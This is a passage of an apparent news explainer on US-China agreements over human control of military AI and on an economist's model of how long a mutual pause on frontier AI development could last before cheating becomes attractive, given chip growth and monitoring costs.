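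The written statements released after the talks do not include that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Its wording would matter a great deal, because a commander who approves a list of a thousand targets chosen by a machine is as "involved" as one who checks each target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was a narrower but clearer promise. The Shenzhen understanding does not limit what either army may buy or build, so it does not change their access.

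### How long could a pause last?

A more ambitious agreement would let each side build up the means to break it while complying, a problem that nuclear treaties did not have. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it that agree to pause the development of stronger models but keep installing chips for their ordinary customers. If one side later breaks the agreement, it has more computing power for developing those models than it had at the start.

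In the model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, learning from the leader supplies 81 per cent of its progress, but there is less to learn as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that has stopped. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles research speed, so research capacity doubles every year. After two years of the pause, a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.74 months.

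As the pause continues, the leader has less time to detect cheating and respond, so both countries need closer monitoring to deter it. Gan finds that voluntary cooperation can last as long as monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In the main example, the cost exceeds that limit once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, almost 19 months into the pause.

| Version of the example | How long cooperation can last |
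|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as even the cheap-monitoring example allows. A better-equipped follower would shorten the possible pause further. With as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

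Gan presents these numbers as an illustration because nobody has measured how quickly China learns from American research or what a government would pay to avoid a catastrophe. The model also includes only the financial cost of monitoring. Inspectors could expose military secrets, and a government that feared this might reject an agreement that looks affordable in the model.

If a pause stops research but lets chips accumulate, cheating becomes faster each year. That trend is more convincing than the dates. Negotiators could slow it by also limiting new chips, which are easier to count than experiments. But hospitals, businesses and ordinary users depend on the same data centres, so a limit strict enough to preserve the agreement would also restrict how many people could use existing models.
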